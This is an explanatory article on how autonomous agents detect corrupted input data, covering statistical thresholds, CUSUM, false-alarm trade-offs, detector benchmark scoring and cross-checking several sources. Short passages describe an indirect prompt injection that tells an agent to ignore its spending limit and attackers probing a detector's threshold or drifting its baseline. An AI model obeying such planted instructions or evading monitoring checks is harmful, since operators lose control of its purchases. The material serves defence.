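# How autonomous agents detect corrupted input data, and where detection fails

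## What a corrupted input is and what a detector can see

The American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2026), describes autonomous agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act without constant human intervention. These programs work in a loop, reading new data after each action. They order stock for shops, balance power grids and repair servers. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, stresses that their actions affect real-world systems. Most of an agent's data comes from instruments, databases and feeds that other people run. If one of these supplies a wrong value, the agent responds to conditions that do not exist.

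A wrong value in a manager's weekly report often does little harm, because the manager may find it odd and call someone before ordering anything. An unsupervised agent turns the same value directly into a purchase or a switching command. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language-model agents, that one poisoned data point does more than give an agent a "bad answer", because the data influence which tools it uses and what it plans next. They also point out that an agent's outputs can later become its inputs. For example, an agent that buys too much stock by mistake will see the surplus in next month's data and have to explain it.

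An operator also cannot count on the agent to notice corrupted input by itself. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested language-model agents on several kinds of tool results. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where nothing had gone wrong.

### A jump in orders

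Suppose a replenishment agent buys goods for a distributor (the numbers here are invented). Stores order about 1,000 units of a product from the distributor each week. The agent's forecast error has a standard deviation of 100 units, so orders fall between 900 and 1,100 in about two weeks out of three. The agent also receives data on the stores' till sales and stock. One week the order feed shows 1,500 units, but till sales and store stock have barely changed.

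The jump has several possible explanations. The stores may be stocking up for a promotion that starts next week, in which case 1,500 is right and the agent should buy. A file transfer may have sent half of the orders twice. Or someone who earns money on larger purchases may have got into the feed and added 500 units. Flat till sales make the jump suspicious, but they don't prove that the data is corrupted, because stores order goods before they sell them.

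Some systems already have a rule for such jumps. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe six language-model agents that they built and tried out with a large supermarket chain. The agents read till data, stock records and supplier information, and one of them drafts the purchase orders. Its prompt, or written instructions, includes a rule to send a product to human review if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. In the published output, the agent flagged avocados at 52% above the average and added the remark "promo event". The invented order of 1,500 units, 50% above the usual level, would also go to review.

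The rule checks the size of a jump but not its cause. The prompt lists four inputs (stock signals, a demand forecast, a supplier catalogue and constraints such as budget limits), none of which is a promotion calendar. The remark about the avocados may have come from the separate forecasting agent, which uses promotional schedules, or the model may have supplied a likely reason itself. Whoever reviews the order would want to know which. The rule also uses the same percentage for every product. A 40% jump is rare for the invented product, where it equals four standard deviations of forecast error, but ordinary for a product whose weekly demand normally swings by that much. The rule also flags only increases, so a feed stuck at too low a value passes.

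How much a missed jump costs depends on what the agent does with the number. Flowr's prompt computes the quantity to buy as

forecast demand × (lead time + safety buffer) − current stock.

Suppose the replenishment agent used the same formula with a lead time of two weeks and a buffer of one week. A demand forecast that is 500 units a week too high would then add 1,500 units to the purchase, because the error applies to all three weeks.

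Flowr is a proof of concept in which a supply chain manager approves orders before they go out, so a person has a chance to catch bad values that the system fails to flag. Managers who knew the manual process rated Flowr's purchase orders 4.7 out of 5, but that rating doesn't measure how often the 40% rule would catch a bad value. Human approval may not last everywhere. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that most uses of language models in supply chains are still narrow, such as forecasting demand or deciding on replenishment, but it also describes an experiment in which agents replaced every human player in the Beer Game, a teaching simulation of a supply chain.

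### Faults, attacks and alarms

A corrupted input is a data value that does not match the fact it reports. The order feed reports what the stores ordered. If they ordered 1,500 units, a value of 1,500 is correct, even if it looks odd or the goods sell badly afterwards.

A fault is a corruption that nobody intended, such as a stuck sensor, a unit error or a file sent twice. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes one in a simulated warehouse. A standard ordering formula counted 936 units as on their way and therefore recommended buying nothing. Google's language model Gemini, which made the final decision, inferred that some earlier orders had been lost and that only 390 units could be expected, so it ordered 210 more.

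An attack is a corruption that someone introduces to make the agent act wrongly. The literature does not always separate attacks from faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "fault" for the cause of any error and includes malicious faults as one class among many. A narrower meaning of "fault" that excludes attacks is more practical for someone building a detector, because an attacker may adapt when the detector improves, while a stuck sensor will not.

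Detectors of both compare reported values with predicted ones. The baseline is the value or range that the agent expects from past data, here 1,000 units. The residual is the difference between the reported value and a predicted one, here 500 units. The prediction can come from the baseline, another source or a model. The threshold is the size of residual above which the detector raises an alarm. In Flowr's rule, the baseline is the four-week average and the threshold is 40% of that average, or 400 units for the invented product.

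A baseline has to include how much the value normally varies, and language models can mistake normal variation for a real change. In another run from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, demand had averaged about 100 units and then came in at 145, which was within two standard deviations and so not unusual. Gemini took it for a lasting shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 units for the next period.

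Any threshold can fail in two directions. A false alarm is an alarm on a correct input. A missed detection is a corrupted input that raises no alarm; Avižienis and colleagues call the equivalent failure "unsignaled". With a threshold of 400 units, the replenishment agent can find itself in any of four situations:

| Stores ordered | Feed shows | Alarm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | no | correct input, no alarm |
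| 1,500 | 1,500 | yes | false alarm |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | yes | corruption detected |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | no | missed detection |

If the avocado promotion was real, Flowr's flag was a false alarm in this sense, though a manager could review and approve it quickly. Reviewing false alarms takes more time as the number of products grows. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of two standard deviations in either direction raises a false alarm about once in 22 weeks for each product. A distributor with 10,000 products would get about 455 a week. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce that to fewer than one a week, but it would usually miss a corruption of 300 units.

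Control engineers build the same trade-off into their detectors. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, study a physical plant under computer control and raise an alarm when

‖r‖ ≥ δ_r + δ_α.

Here r is the residual, ‖r‖ is its size, δ_r is a bound on the average residual in normal operation, and δ_α is an extra margin that the designer picks to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit α.

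Their detector sits next to the controller, so it receives only the measurements that arrive and the commands the controller sends. If someone alters a measurement on the way, the detector never receives the original. The replenishment agent is in the same position. It has no access to the first column of the table above, only to the 1,500 in the feed and whatever else it can read.

### What a single record can show

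Some corruptions are visible in the record itself. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, generates bad tool results that common sense or basic logic should expose. Examples include a count of −5 items, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, a total of 10 given for a list of two items, and a product marked available with zero stock. An agent can catch many of these errors with simple rules.

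Other corrupted inputs leave no trace in the record. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue and receives $450,000 for Store A, when the amount belongs to Store B. The amount is positive, plausible and even correct, so a range check can't catch the error. The agent has to go back to the table that links amounts to stores. An order of 1,500 units is similar, since the number is possible.

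False data also differ from instructions hidden in data, which have been studied extensively in work on language-model agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the model obeys it as if its user had written it. For example, someone could add a sentence to an order's comment field telling the agent to ignore its spending limit. Yang and colleagues mostly study manipulations of this kind. Tao and Yin's test changes only the evidence that a tool returns and leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Corrupted-input detection deals with this second kind of manipulation. A filter that strips commands out of incoming text would let the 1,500 through, because a quantity field is supposed to contain a number.

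### What the attacker can reach, know and wait for

Whether a check works against an attack depends on the attacker. Teixeira and colleagues describe attackers by their prior knowledge of the system, the signals they can read and the signals they can alter. For an agent's inputs, three questions are convenient, one of which concerns time.

Attackers differ in which sources they can write to. A source is any sensor, database, feed or tool from which the agent gets a value, and it is compromised if an attacker can set the values it reports. A clerk with a login to the ordering system can change the order feed but probably not the tills. Someone who controls the server that carries the order, sales and stock feeds can change all three. Sources are independent only if they do not fail together and no attacker can change them through one point of access, so these three feeds are not independent.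 Attackers may also act on the world and falsify the data to hide what they did. Teixeira and colleagues cite work on an irrigation system in which the attacker pumps water out and hides the loss with false level readings.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. NIST (2025) classifies attackers on machine learning systems as white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. It calls an attack adaptive if it takes the defence into account, and warns that researchers have often tested defences against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to break them later. Knowledge of a detector can be easy to get. Flowr's prompt is published, so anyone can work out that a rise of 39% needs no review under the 40% rule. An attacker who can see the normal weekly figures can also estimate the baseline without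 seeing the code.

*Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021), which models attackers on power grids, treats the number of failed attempts an attacker can tolerate as part of their opportunity. This number matters a good deal for a fixed threshold. Suppose an attacker knows only that the replenishment agent's limit lies somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 units, and can see whether an order went to review. They can find the limit to within a unit in about ten tries by halving the interval each time. That takes ten seconds on a sensor that reports every second, but on a weekly feed it takes ten weeks and probably sets off several alarms, which a careful operator would investigate. A patient attacker can also make small changes week after week instead of the single large change that an attacker in a hurry needs.

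### Three families of check

A plausible value looks the same whether it is true or false, so the agent has to compare it with something else. It can compare an input with its own history, as Flowr's rule does. This needs no second source and makes 1,500 stand out against a run of weeks near 1,000, but an attacker needs to control only the order feed to choose what data the check receives. The agent can also get the same quantity from several sources, for instance by fetching the week's orders directly from the stores' own systems. People often call this cross-validation, though statisticians use that term for fitting a model on some parts of a data set and testing it on the rest. Comparing sources is only as reliable as the sources are independent. Finally, the agent can compare different quantities that ought to move together, such as orders, till sales and stock, or apply a balance check,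 which tests whether goods received, sold and stocked add up. If the clerk with a login to the ordering system kept inflating orders by half, these comparisons would show that the stores were neither selling the extra goods nor holding them in stock.

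## Comparing an input with its own history

The replenishment agent can check the order feed without a second source by forecasting the next value from earlier ones and measuring how far the reported value is from the forecast. Factory engineers have monitored production lines in a similar way since the 1920s, so statisticians know a lot about how often the method is wrong.

### From forecast to alarm

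The replenishment agent forecasts the next value, subtracts the forecast from the value that arrives, divides this residual by the usual size of its forecast errors and compares the result with a threshold. If x(t) is the reported value, f(t) the forecast and σ the standard deviation of past forecast errors, the scaled residual is

z(t) = (x(t) − f(t)) / σ.

For the order of 1,500 units, z = (1,500 − 1,000) / 100 = 5. This exceeds a common threshold of three standard deviations, so the agent raises an alarm. Dividing by σ lets one threshold serve every product, unlike Flowr's 40% rule.

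The forecast has to allow for season and trend. If stores always order about 1,600 units of the product in mid-December, an order of 1,500 in that week is one standard deviation too low, not five too high. A simple way to remove a trend is to check the change from one value to the next instead of the value itself. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) does this for data pipelines at Microsoft, programs that process a new batch of data every hour or day. In one of its examples, the number of rows in a table of website visits grows from 100,000 to 153,000. An average over the whole period would fit neither the early days nor the late ones, but the table grows by only a few thousand rows a day, so a sudden increase of 20,000 would stand out. For a weekly pattern, the same method subtracts the value from a week earlier.

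In *A Framework for Detecting Defects in Sequential Inputs to Modeling and Simulation*, Brown (2025) predicts the next point of a rocket's path from past values alone, using a fitted curve, a standard time-series model (ARIMA) and a neural network. He marks the reported point as a defect if it falls outside limits around the prediction, and reports that this caught defects as the data arrived.

What a residual of five standard deviations means depends on how forecast errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a correct order lands that far out about once in 1.7 million weeks. If nothing is known about the distribution except its mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality gives a much weaker guarantee. It limits the chance of a residual of β or more to

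(σ / β)²,

which is 1 in 25 for β = 5σ. Tu and colleagues use this bound for statistics of unknown shape and tighter ones for counts and averages. Store orders probably fall somewhere between the two figures, because promotions produce large jumps far more often than a normal distribution predicts. A distributor with several years of checked data can count how often correct orders exceeded the threshold and use that figure instead.

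### Small deviations that last

Suppose the clerk with a login to the ordering system adds 100 units to each week's reported order. The average rises to 1,100, a shift of one standard deviation. Each week then has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the three-sigma threshold, so the first alarm takes 44 weeks on average.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, finds such shifts sooner by adding up small deviations. It keeps a running sum

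S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k comes off every week, so ordinary noise pulls the sum back towards zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of low weeks doesn't build up a credit that would hide a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains that k should be half the shift one wants to catch. This choice gives the shortest delay among all tests with the same average time between false alarms. The usual default of k = 0.5 therefore aims at a shift of one standard deviation.

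With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten weeks of inflated orders might look like this (the orders are invented):

| Week | Reported orders | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1,040 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1,090 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 990 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1,180 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1,110 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1,030 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1,170 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1,130 | 1.3 | 5.7 (alarm) |

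None of the ten orders comes near the three-sigma threshold of 1,300 units. Each week adds about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum, so it should take about ten weeks to reach 5. The exact average is 10.38 weeks, according to a table published by the statistics software company SAS. By then the feed has overstated orders by about 1,000 units in total.

The same table gives an average of 930.89 weeks, or almost 18 years, between false alarms for a test that looks only for increases. Adding a second sum to detect decreases would halve this to 465.44 weeks. A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, as these figures for the one-sided test with k = 0.5 show. The last column divides 10,000 products by the average time between false alarms.

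| h | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to catch a shift of one standard deviation | False alarms a week among 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 30 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 4 |

Going from 5 to 6 leaves corruption undetected for two more weeks but removes almost two thirds of the false alarms. The better choice depends on how much a week of bad purchases costs compared with a planner's time.

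These figures are averages, and individual waits vary a lot. Even with a mean of 931 weeks, roughly one product in ten would have a false alarm within two years. The figures also hold only if forecast errors are independent and normally distributed and the agent knows the true mean and standard deviation. If a high week tends to follow another high week, false alarms are more frequent than the table shows.

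CUSUM is a poor choice for detecting a sudden jump. An order of 1,500 units raises the sum from 0 to 4.5, just under the limit of 5, while the simple threshold raises an alarm in the same week. Running both tests covers both cases but produces more false alarms than either test alone.

An agent with frequent readings can also average several of them before it applies the simple threshold. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide, notes that averaging four readings makes a shift of one standard deviation as easy to detect as a shift of two in single readings. Detection then takes about six averages, or 25 readings, instead of 44. This is still slower than CUSUM. With weekly orders, each average of four would also take a month to collect.

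### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the distributor checks 10,000 series every day at three standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, each check has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the agent raises 10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a day. Suppose also that one series a day is really corrupted and the check catches it 90% of the time. Then the share of alarms that are true is

0.9 / (0.9 + 27) ≈ 3%.

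This share is the check's precision, and the share of corruptions it catches (here 90%) is its recall. A planner who investigates every alarm would find about 30 false alarms for each real corruption. Precision is low because corruption is rare, and it would rise to only 3.6% even if the check caught every corruption.

A higher threshold helps much more, but it misses more corruptions. A corruption that the check catches 90% of the time at a threshold of three standard deviations must shift the value by about 4.3 standard deviations. At a threshold of four, false alarms fall to about 0.6 a day and half of all alarms are true, but the check catches only 61% of these corruptions. At five, nearly every alarm is true, but the check misses three in four of these corruptions.

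*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at Meta, which retrains its prediction models every few hours or days on new data that can have tens of thousands of columns. An early alert notified an engineer when the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced it. Some got better precision by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually gave up the method.

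The replacement, called GATE, groups columns that usually move together and monitors each group, since one upstream problem can disturb hundreds of related columns. On Instagram data, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of the baseline method. Meta counts a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse, so an alarm about a broken but unimportant column counts as false. That definition is too lenient for a replenishment agent, which may buy goods based on a single number.

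Tu and colleagues let the operator set a limit on false alarms. Their program generates many possible rules for each column, such as a permitted range for the row count or for the share of empty values, and estimates from past data how often each rule would raise a false alarm. It then damages copies of the data in 60 ways, for example by changing units or deleting values, and selects rules that catch as much of the damage as possible while keeping the total false-alarm rate within the limit. For the distributor's 10,000 series, a limit of 0.1% per check would still allow up to ten false alarms a day, and 0.01%, which they also mention, would allow at most one.

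### A real change looks the same

The 27 false alarms a day come from chance variation alone. Real changes in demand add more, and no improvement in the forecast can remove all of them, because a history check uses only the past values and the new one. The agent receives 1,500 after a run of values near 1,000 whether the stores order 1,500 units for a promotion or order 1,000 and the clerk adds 500. Any method that uses only these numbers must give the same answer in both cases.

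Brown gives the example of a flight path in which one reported position lies apart from the rest. The object may have moved there, or the report may be wrong.

Waiting for more data sometimes helps, but the replenishment agent has to decide this week what to buy. Later values can also fit both explanations. A file sent twice and a one-week promotion both raise orders for a single week. A change of units lasts until someone fixes it, so it resembles a lasting change in demand. Tu and colleagues cite a case at Google in which the field for a web document's age switched from days to hours, so a 30-day-old document had an age of 720. A jump by a factor of 24 is suspicious, but a switch between cases of 10 and cases of 12 would look like a modest change in demand.

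Some real changes are predictable. Shankar and colleagues give the example of Black Friday, which temporarily raises user activity and ad clicks. They compare each day with several individual past days instead of a single average, so that weekend data doesn't look wrong just because it differs from Friday's. A distributor could likewise add its promotion calendar to the forecast. If the forecast with promotions included is 1,450 units for the week, 1,500 is unremarkable. But the agent then relies on a second input, and someone trying to hide a false order could add a false promotion to the calendar.

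No calendar of expected events included the demand shifts of 2020. When governments closed restaurants and schools that spring, households in many countries bought far more flour, toilet paper and hand sanitiser than usual, while orders for catering supplies collapsed. A history check would have raised alarms on a large share of a distributor's products in the same week, even though most of the data was correct. An agent that rejected the new values would have kept buying for restaurants that were closed. Any real corruption that week would also have been hard to find among so many alarms.

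### Whether the baseline should keep learning

After such a change, the agent needs a new baseline. One option is to recompute it continually from recent data. Shankar and colleagues note that fixed limits become outdated, and describe a rolling alternative that permits values within a chosen number of standard deviations of the average, both calculated from the last seven days. A baseline frozen in February 2020 would have raised alarms for months, while a rolling one would have adjusted within weeks. The growing table of website visits would also soon exceed any fixed range.

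A learning baseline also learns from corrupted data. Suppose the replenishment agent uses seven weeks in the same way, and the first false order of 1,500 units enters the window along with six ordinary weeks. The average rises to 1,071 and the standard deviation roughly doubles to about 200. A second order of 1,500 is then only about two standard deviations above the average and raises no alarm, even if nobody intended the first to mask it.

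CUSUM also fails when the baseline adapts quickly. Suppose the forecast is a four-week average and orders shift upwards by one standard deviation. The average residual is 1 in the first week, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and then 0 once the forecast has caught up. With k = 0.5, these weeks add only about 0.75 to the sum before the contributions turn negative, so the shift almost never brings the sum near 5. An attacker can use the same effect to move the baseline deliberately.

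Corrupted data can do harm even after someone fixes the source. In an example from Shankar and colleagues, a new release of the Facebook app has no working sound, so the data about audio use is wrong. Models retrained on that data adapt to it, and their predictions get worse again when the sound returns. Similarly, a seasonal forecast for spring 2021 based on the same weeks of 2020 would have predicted another rush for toilet paper.

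A frozen baseline avoids these problems if the data behind it is correct. Tu and colleagues assume it is, because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. However, someone has to decide when to replace the baseline, which is a lot of work for 10,000 products.

As a compromise, an operator can keep flagged values out of a learning baseline until a person approves them. This stops a single false order from widening the limits, but it requires prompt reviews. If demand has really moved to 1,500 and nobody approves the new values, the baseline stays at 1,000 and the agent raises an alarm every week. An operator can also keep both kinds of baseline, using the rolling one to catch sudden jumps and a frozen one, reviewed perhaps every quarter, to measure how far the rolling one has moved. This seems better for slowly changing products, because a frozen baseline most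 clearly shows the slow drift that a rolling one absorbs.

### Detection rates in recent tests

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 such detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He took recordings of normal operation, altered some of the readings and commands as an attacker might, and allowed each detector false alarms on 0.1% of normal samples. With one sample every 30 seconds, that is about three false alarms a day, compared with about 29 at a 1% rate.

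The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector of each type flagged. The "classical" detectors are older statistical methods, such as measuring how far a whole set of readings lies from its past average. The "neural" detectors are an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal data, and a network that forecasts the next values. The alterations stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so an alarm that checks only that range would have missed them.

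| Alteration | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

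The neural detectors did much worse on the real plant than the simulator results suggested. The classical detectors mostly did about as well as they had on the simulator, except against the flow oscillation. No detector caught the replay, in which old readings replace live ones. A check against history would be expected to miss it, because the replayed values come from that history.

Some features of the test make the detectors look better than they are. Blakely trained them on a period that included the test window, and choosing the best detector of each type after seeing the results favours the type with more detectors. His simulated attacker also doesn't adapt to the detector. Most of these detectors combine data from many sensors, so the results are probably better than a check on one series alone would achieve. However, a detector can flag a small share of the altered samples and still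 reveal an attack. One that flags 10% of them would raise about 12 alarms in an hour-long attack if it scored every sample, compared with about one every eight hours in normal operation.

One of the classical detectors scores how quickly each reading changes and ignores its level. When Blakely shifted a sensor by a constant amount, the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same, and on the real plant the detector did no better than chance. When he pinned sensors to a fixed value, it did slightly worse than chance, because a stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. A detector that compared levels found the pinned sensors easily. An agent that removes trends by differencing should therefore check the levels as well.

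*costream* (2025) tested wearable fall detectors on continuous recordings and measured the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. At one threshold, a detector caught 74.8% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, or about eight a day, which may be too many for someone who lives alone. At a lower threshold, it caught 94% of falls, but false alarms rose to 3.41 an hour, or about 82 a day.

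The largest of these tests on business data is by Tu and colleagues, who followed 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines through 60 runs each. They report that their program had better precision and recall than every method they compared it with. Google's and Amazon's data validation tools, with their recommended settings, had high precision but low recall because they applied the same fixed rules to every pipeline. Tu and colleagues' program had the most trouble catching small errors within numbers. This is a concern for an agent that buys goods, since one wrong digit can turn 1,000 into 1,500.

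Their precision figures also come from a test set in which corruption was common. It had 60,000 checks on real data, which they assumed was correct, and 40,000 on data they had replaced or damaged. A detector that catches 90% of corruptions and flags 1% of correct inputs would have a precision of 98% on that test set, but below 1% on the distributor's 10,000 series with one corruption a day.

### Scores that flatter a detector

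Published scores for anomaly detectors can also be misleading. Many studies report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For years they calculated it after a step called point adjustment, which counts a whole corrupted stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading within it.

If a sensor fault corrupts 500 consecutive readings in a series of 10,000, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random will flag about 5 corrupted readings and 95 correct ones, for an F1 of about 0.02. But it will almost certainly hit the corrupted stretch at least once, and point adjustment then counts all 500 corrupted readings as detected, which raises the F1 to about 0.91. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, got 0.89 for random scores in a similar test on artificial data. On 250 real series, the best of six genuine detectors had a median F1 of 1.00 with point adjustment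 and 0.61 without it. *PaAno* (2026), which proposes a new detector, attributes an "illusion of effectiveness" around sophisticated methods to point adjustment and threshold tuning.

Researchers have since introduced stricter scores, and Lyu tested whether random detectors could still do well on them. A single random attempt mostly didn't. On the most lenient of these scores, it came within 10% of the best real detector on 11% of the series. But researchers often run a method several times and report the best result. When Lyu did the same with 41 random attempts, the best one came that close on 98% of the series.

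A random detector can also score well on the widely used AUC, the probability that a detector gives a corrupted reading a higher score than a correct one. Random detectors average 0.5, but each series in the main test had only one anomaly, so a random detector could score high by luck. The best of 41 random attempts came close to the best real detector on 60% of the series. For scores based on precision, the figure was mostly below 10%, because random alarms are nearly always false when anomalies are rare. Lyu recommends these scores and asks researchers to state how many runs they made. On one of the other benchmarks, however, the best of 41 random attempts came close on a quarter of the series or more, even with these scores.

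A detector with a good AUC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors for surveillance video. On footage from datasets they weren't trained on, the detectors raised a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour when set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames. An hour of video at ten frames a second has only 36,000 frames, so flagging frames at random would have done about as well. When the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was still 26,406.

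Researchers also often choose the threshold after seeing the answers, picking whichever value gives each model the best score on each series. *DQE* (2026) criticises this practice. An agent can't do this because it has to fix its threshold before the data arrives. *DQE* also notes that many scores treat one long false alarm the same as several short ones with the same total duration, although the short ones interrupt an operator more often.

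How heavily a score should penalise false alarms depends on what operators do about them. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proposes a score called LARM, which assumes that an operator may switch a detector off after its first false alarm. This assumption is harsh, but the engineers at Meta did silence their alerts. In one comparison, the method with the best F1 scored clearly lower on LARM. A less strict version of the score tolerates some false alarms, and it gives a lower rank than LARM does to a detector that never raises an alarm.

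For industrial networks, *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the number of attacks detected separately from the alarm burden. It fixes the thresholds before scoring and matches each alarm to at most one attack, so one alarm left on all day can't count as detecting several attacks.

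## Asking several sources for the same quantity

An agent can use a second record of the same orders to tell a real jump from a false one, which it can't do with a history check. If the order feed and the stores' own systems both show 1,500 units, the stores probably did order that much. If the stores' systems show 1,000, one of the two records is wrong.

### Two sources

Two records of the same orders usually agree far more closely than a forecast agrees with the orders. The agent's forecasts miss by about 100 units, but the feed and the stores' systems might differ by only 10, because of late entries and cancellations. If the clerk adds 100 units a week, the gap between the records is ten standard deviations in the first week. CUSUM needed about ten weeks to find the same shift. Promotions also stop causing false alarms, since they raise both records together.

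The agent cannot tell from the comparison which record is correct. If one shows 1,500 and the other 1,000, their average of 1,250 is wrong whichever record is right. If the agent chose the value closer to its baseline, it would be wrong in a promotion week when the stores' systems had failed to update.

The Boeing 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that each measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, quoting French investigators, explains that the 737-800 displays a warning when the two differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. The delay filters out brief disturbances. The warning doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

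The first version of MCAS, flight-control software on the newer 737 MAX, did not make even this comparison. MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. The MAX 8 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, 2023), but MCAS acted on only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that this reliance on a single sensor contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. The left sensor on that aircraft read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

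Five months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off. French investigators concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken its vane, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*. The left sensor then showed about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

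Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It doesn't have to work out which sensor is wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A replenishment agent that stopped buying whenever two records disagreed would eventually leave the shelves empty, so a third source is more useful to it.

### Three sources and the median

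Suppose the agent also reads the delivery bookings in the carrier's system. The order feed shows 1,500 units, the stores' systems show 1,004 and the bookings show 998. The median is the middle value after sorting:

998, **1,004**, 1,500.

The mean of the three would be 1,167. If the clerk raised the false order to a million units, the mean would rise to about 334,000 but the median would still be 1,004. If the clerk entered 0 instead, the median would fall to 998. Whatever number the clerk enters, the median stays between the two correct records.

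An agent that takes the median needs 2f + 1 sources to tolerate f bad ones, so it needs three sources to tolerate one bad source and five to tolerate two. At least f + 1 of the values are then correct. At most f values can lie below the median and at most f above it, so the median must fall within the range of the correct values. With only 2f sources, f bad ones could all report 1,500 while the f correct ones report 1,000, and the agent would have no majority.

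The median is only as precise as the correct sources. If the stores' systems and the bookings each missed or double-counted a few orders, so that one showed 900 and the other 1,100, the clerk could move the median anywhere between those figures.

Some designs use three sources without taking their median. The flight computers of the Airbus A330 averaged the first two of three angle-of-attack sensors and compared all three to reject bad values. After a disagreement, they held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. In October 2008, false spikes about 1.2 seconds apart passed this check on a Qantas flight. The aircraft pitched down sharply, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus kept the average but removed the 1.2-second hold, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The new software also checked whether the three sensors were consistent and whether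 any of them oscillated.

### Ranges instead of single values

Sources often differ in precision, and taking the median doesn't account for this. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method in which each source supplies a range that should contain the true value. If at most f of n ranges are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of them. The agent finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f ranges and keeps the range between them.

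With three sources and at most one bad one, two ranges have to overlap:

| Source | Range |
|---|---|
| Order feed | 1,480–1,520 |
| Stores' systems | 980–1,040 |
| Delivery bookings | 1,010–1,080 |

The ranges from the stores' systems and the bookings overlap from 1,010 to 1,040, a region narrower than any of the three ranges. The feed's range lies entirely outside this region, so the feed must be wrong. To find the region, a program sorts all the endpoints and goes through them in ascending order, adding one to a count where a range begins and subtracting one where a range ends. The region starts where the count first reaches n − f and ends where it last falls below n − f.

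The method can't always identify the bad source. Suppose three sources give the ranges 950–1,010, 990–1,090 and 1,070–1,120. The first two overlap at 990–1,010 and the last two at 1,070–1,090. Either the lowest or the highest range is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the data. Marzullo's rule returns 990–1,090, which includes values between 1,010 and 1,070 that cannot be correct because only one range covers them.

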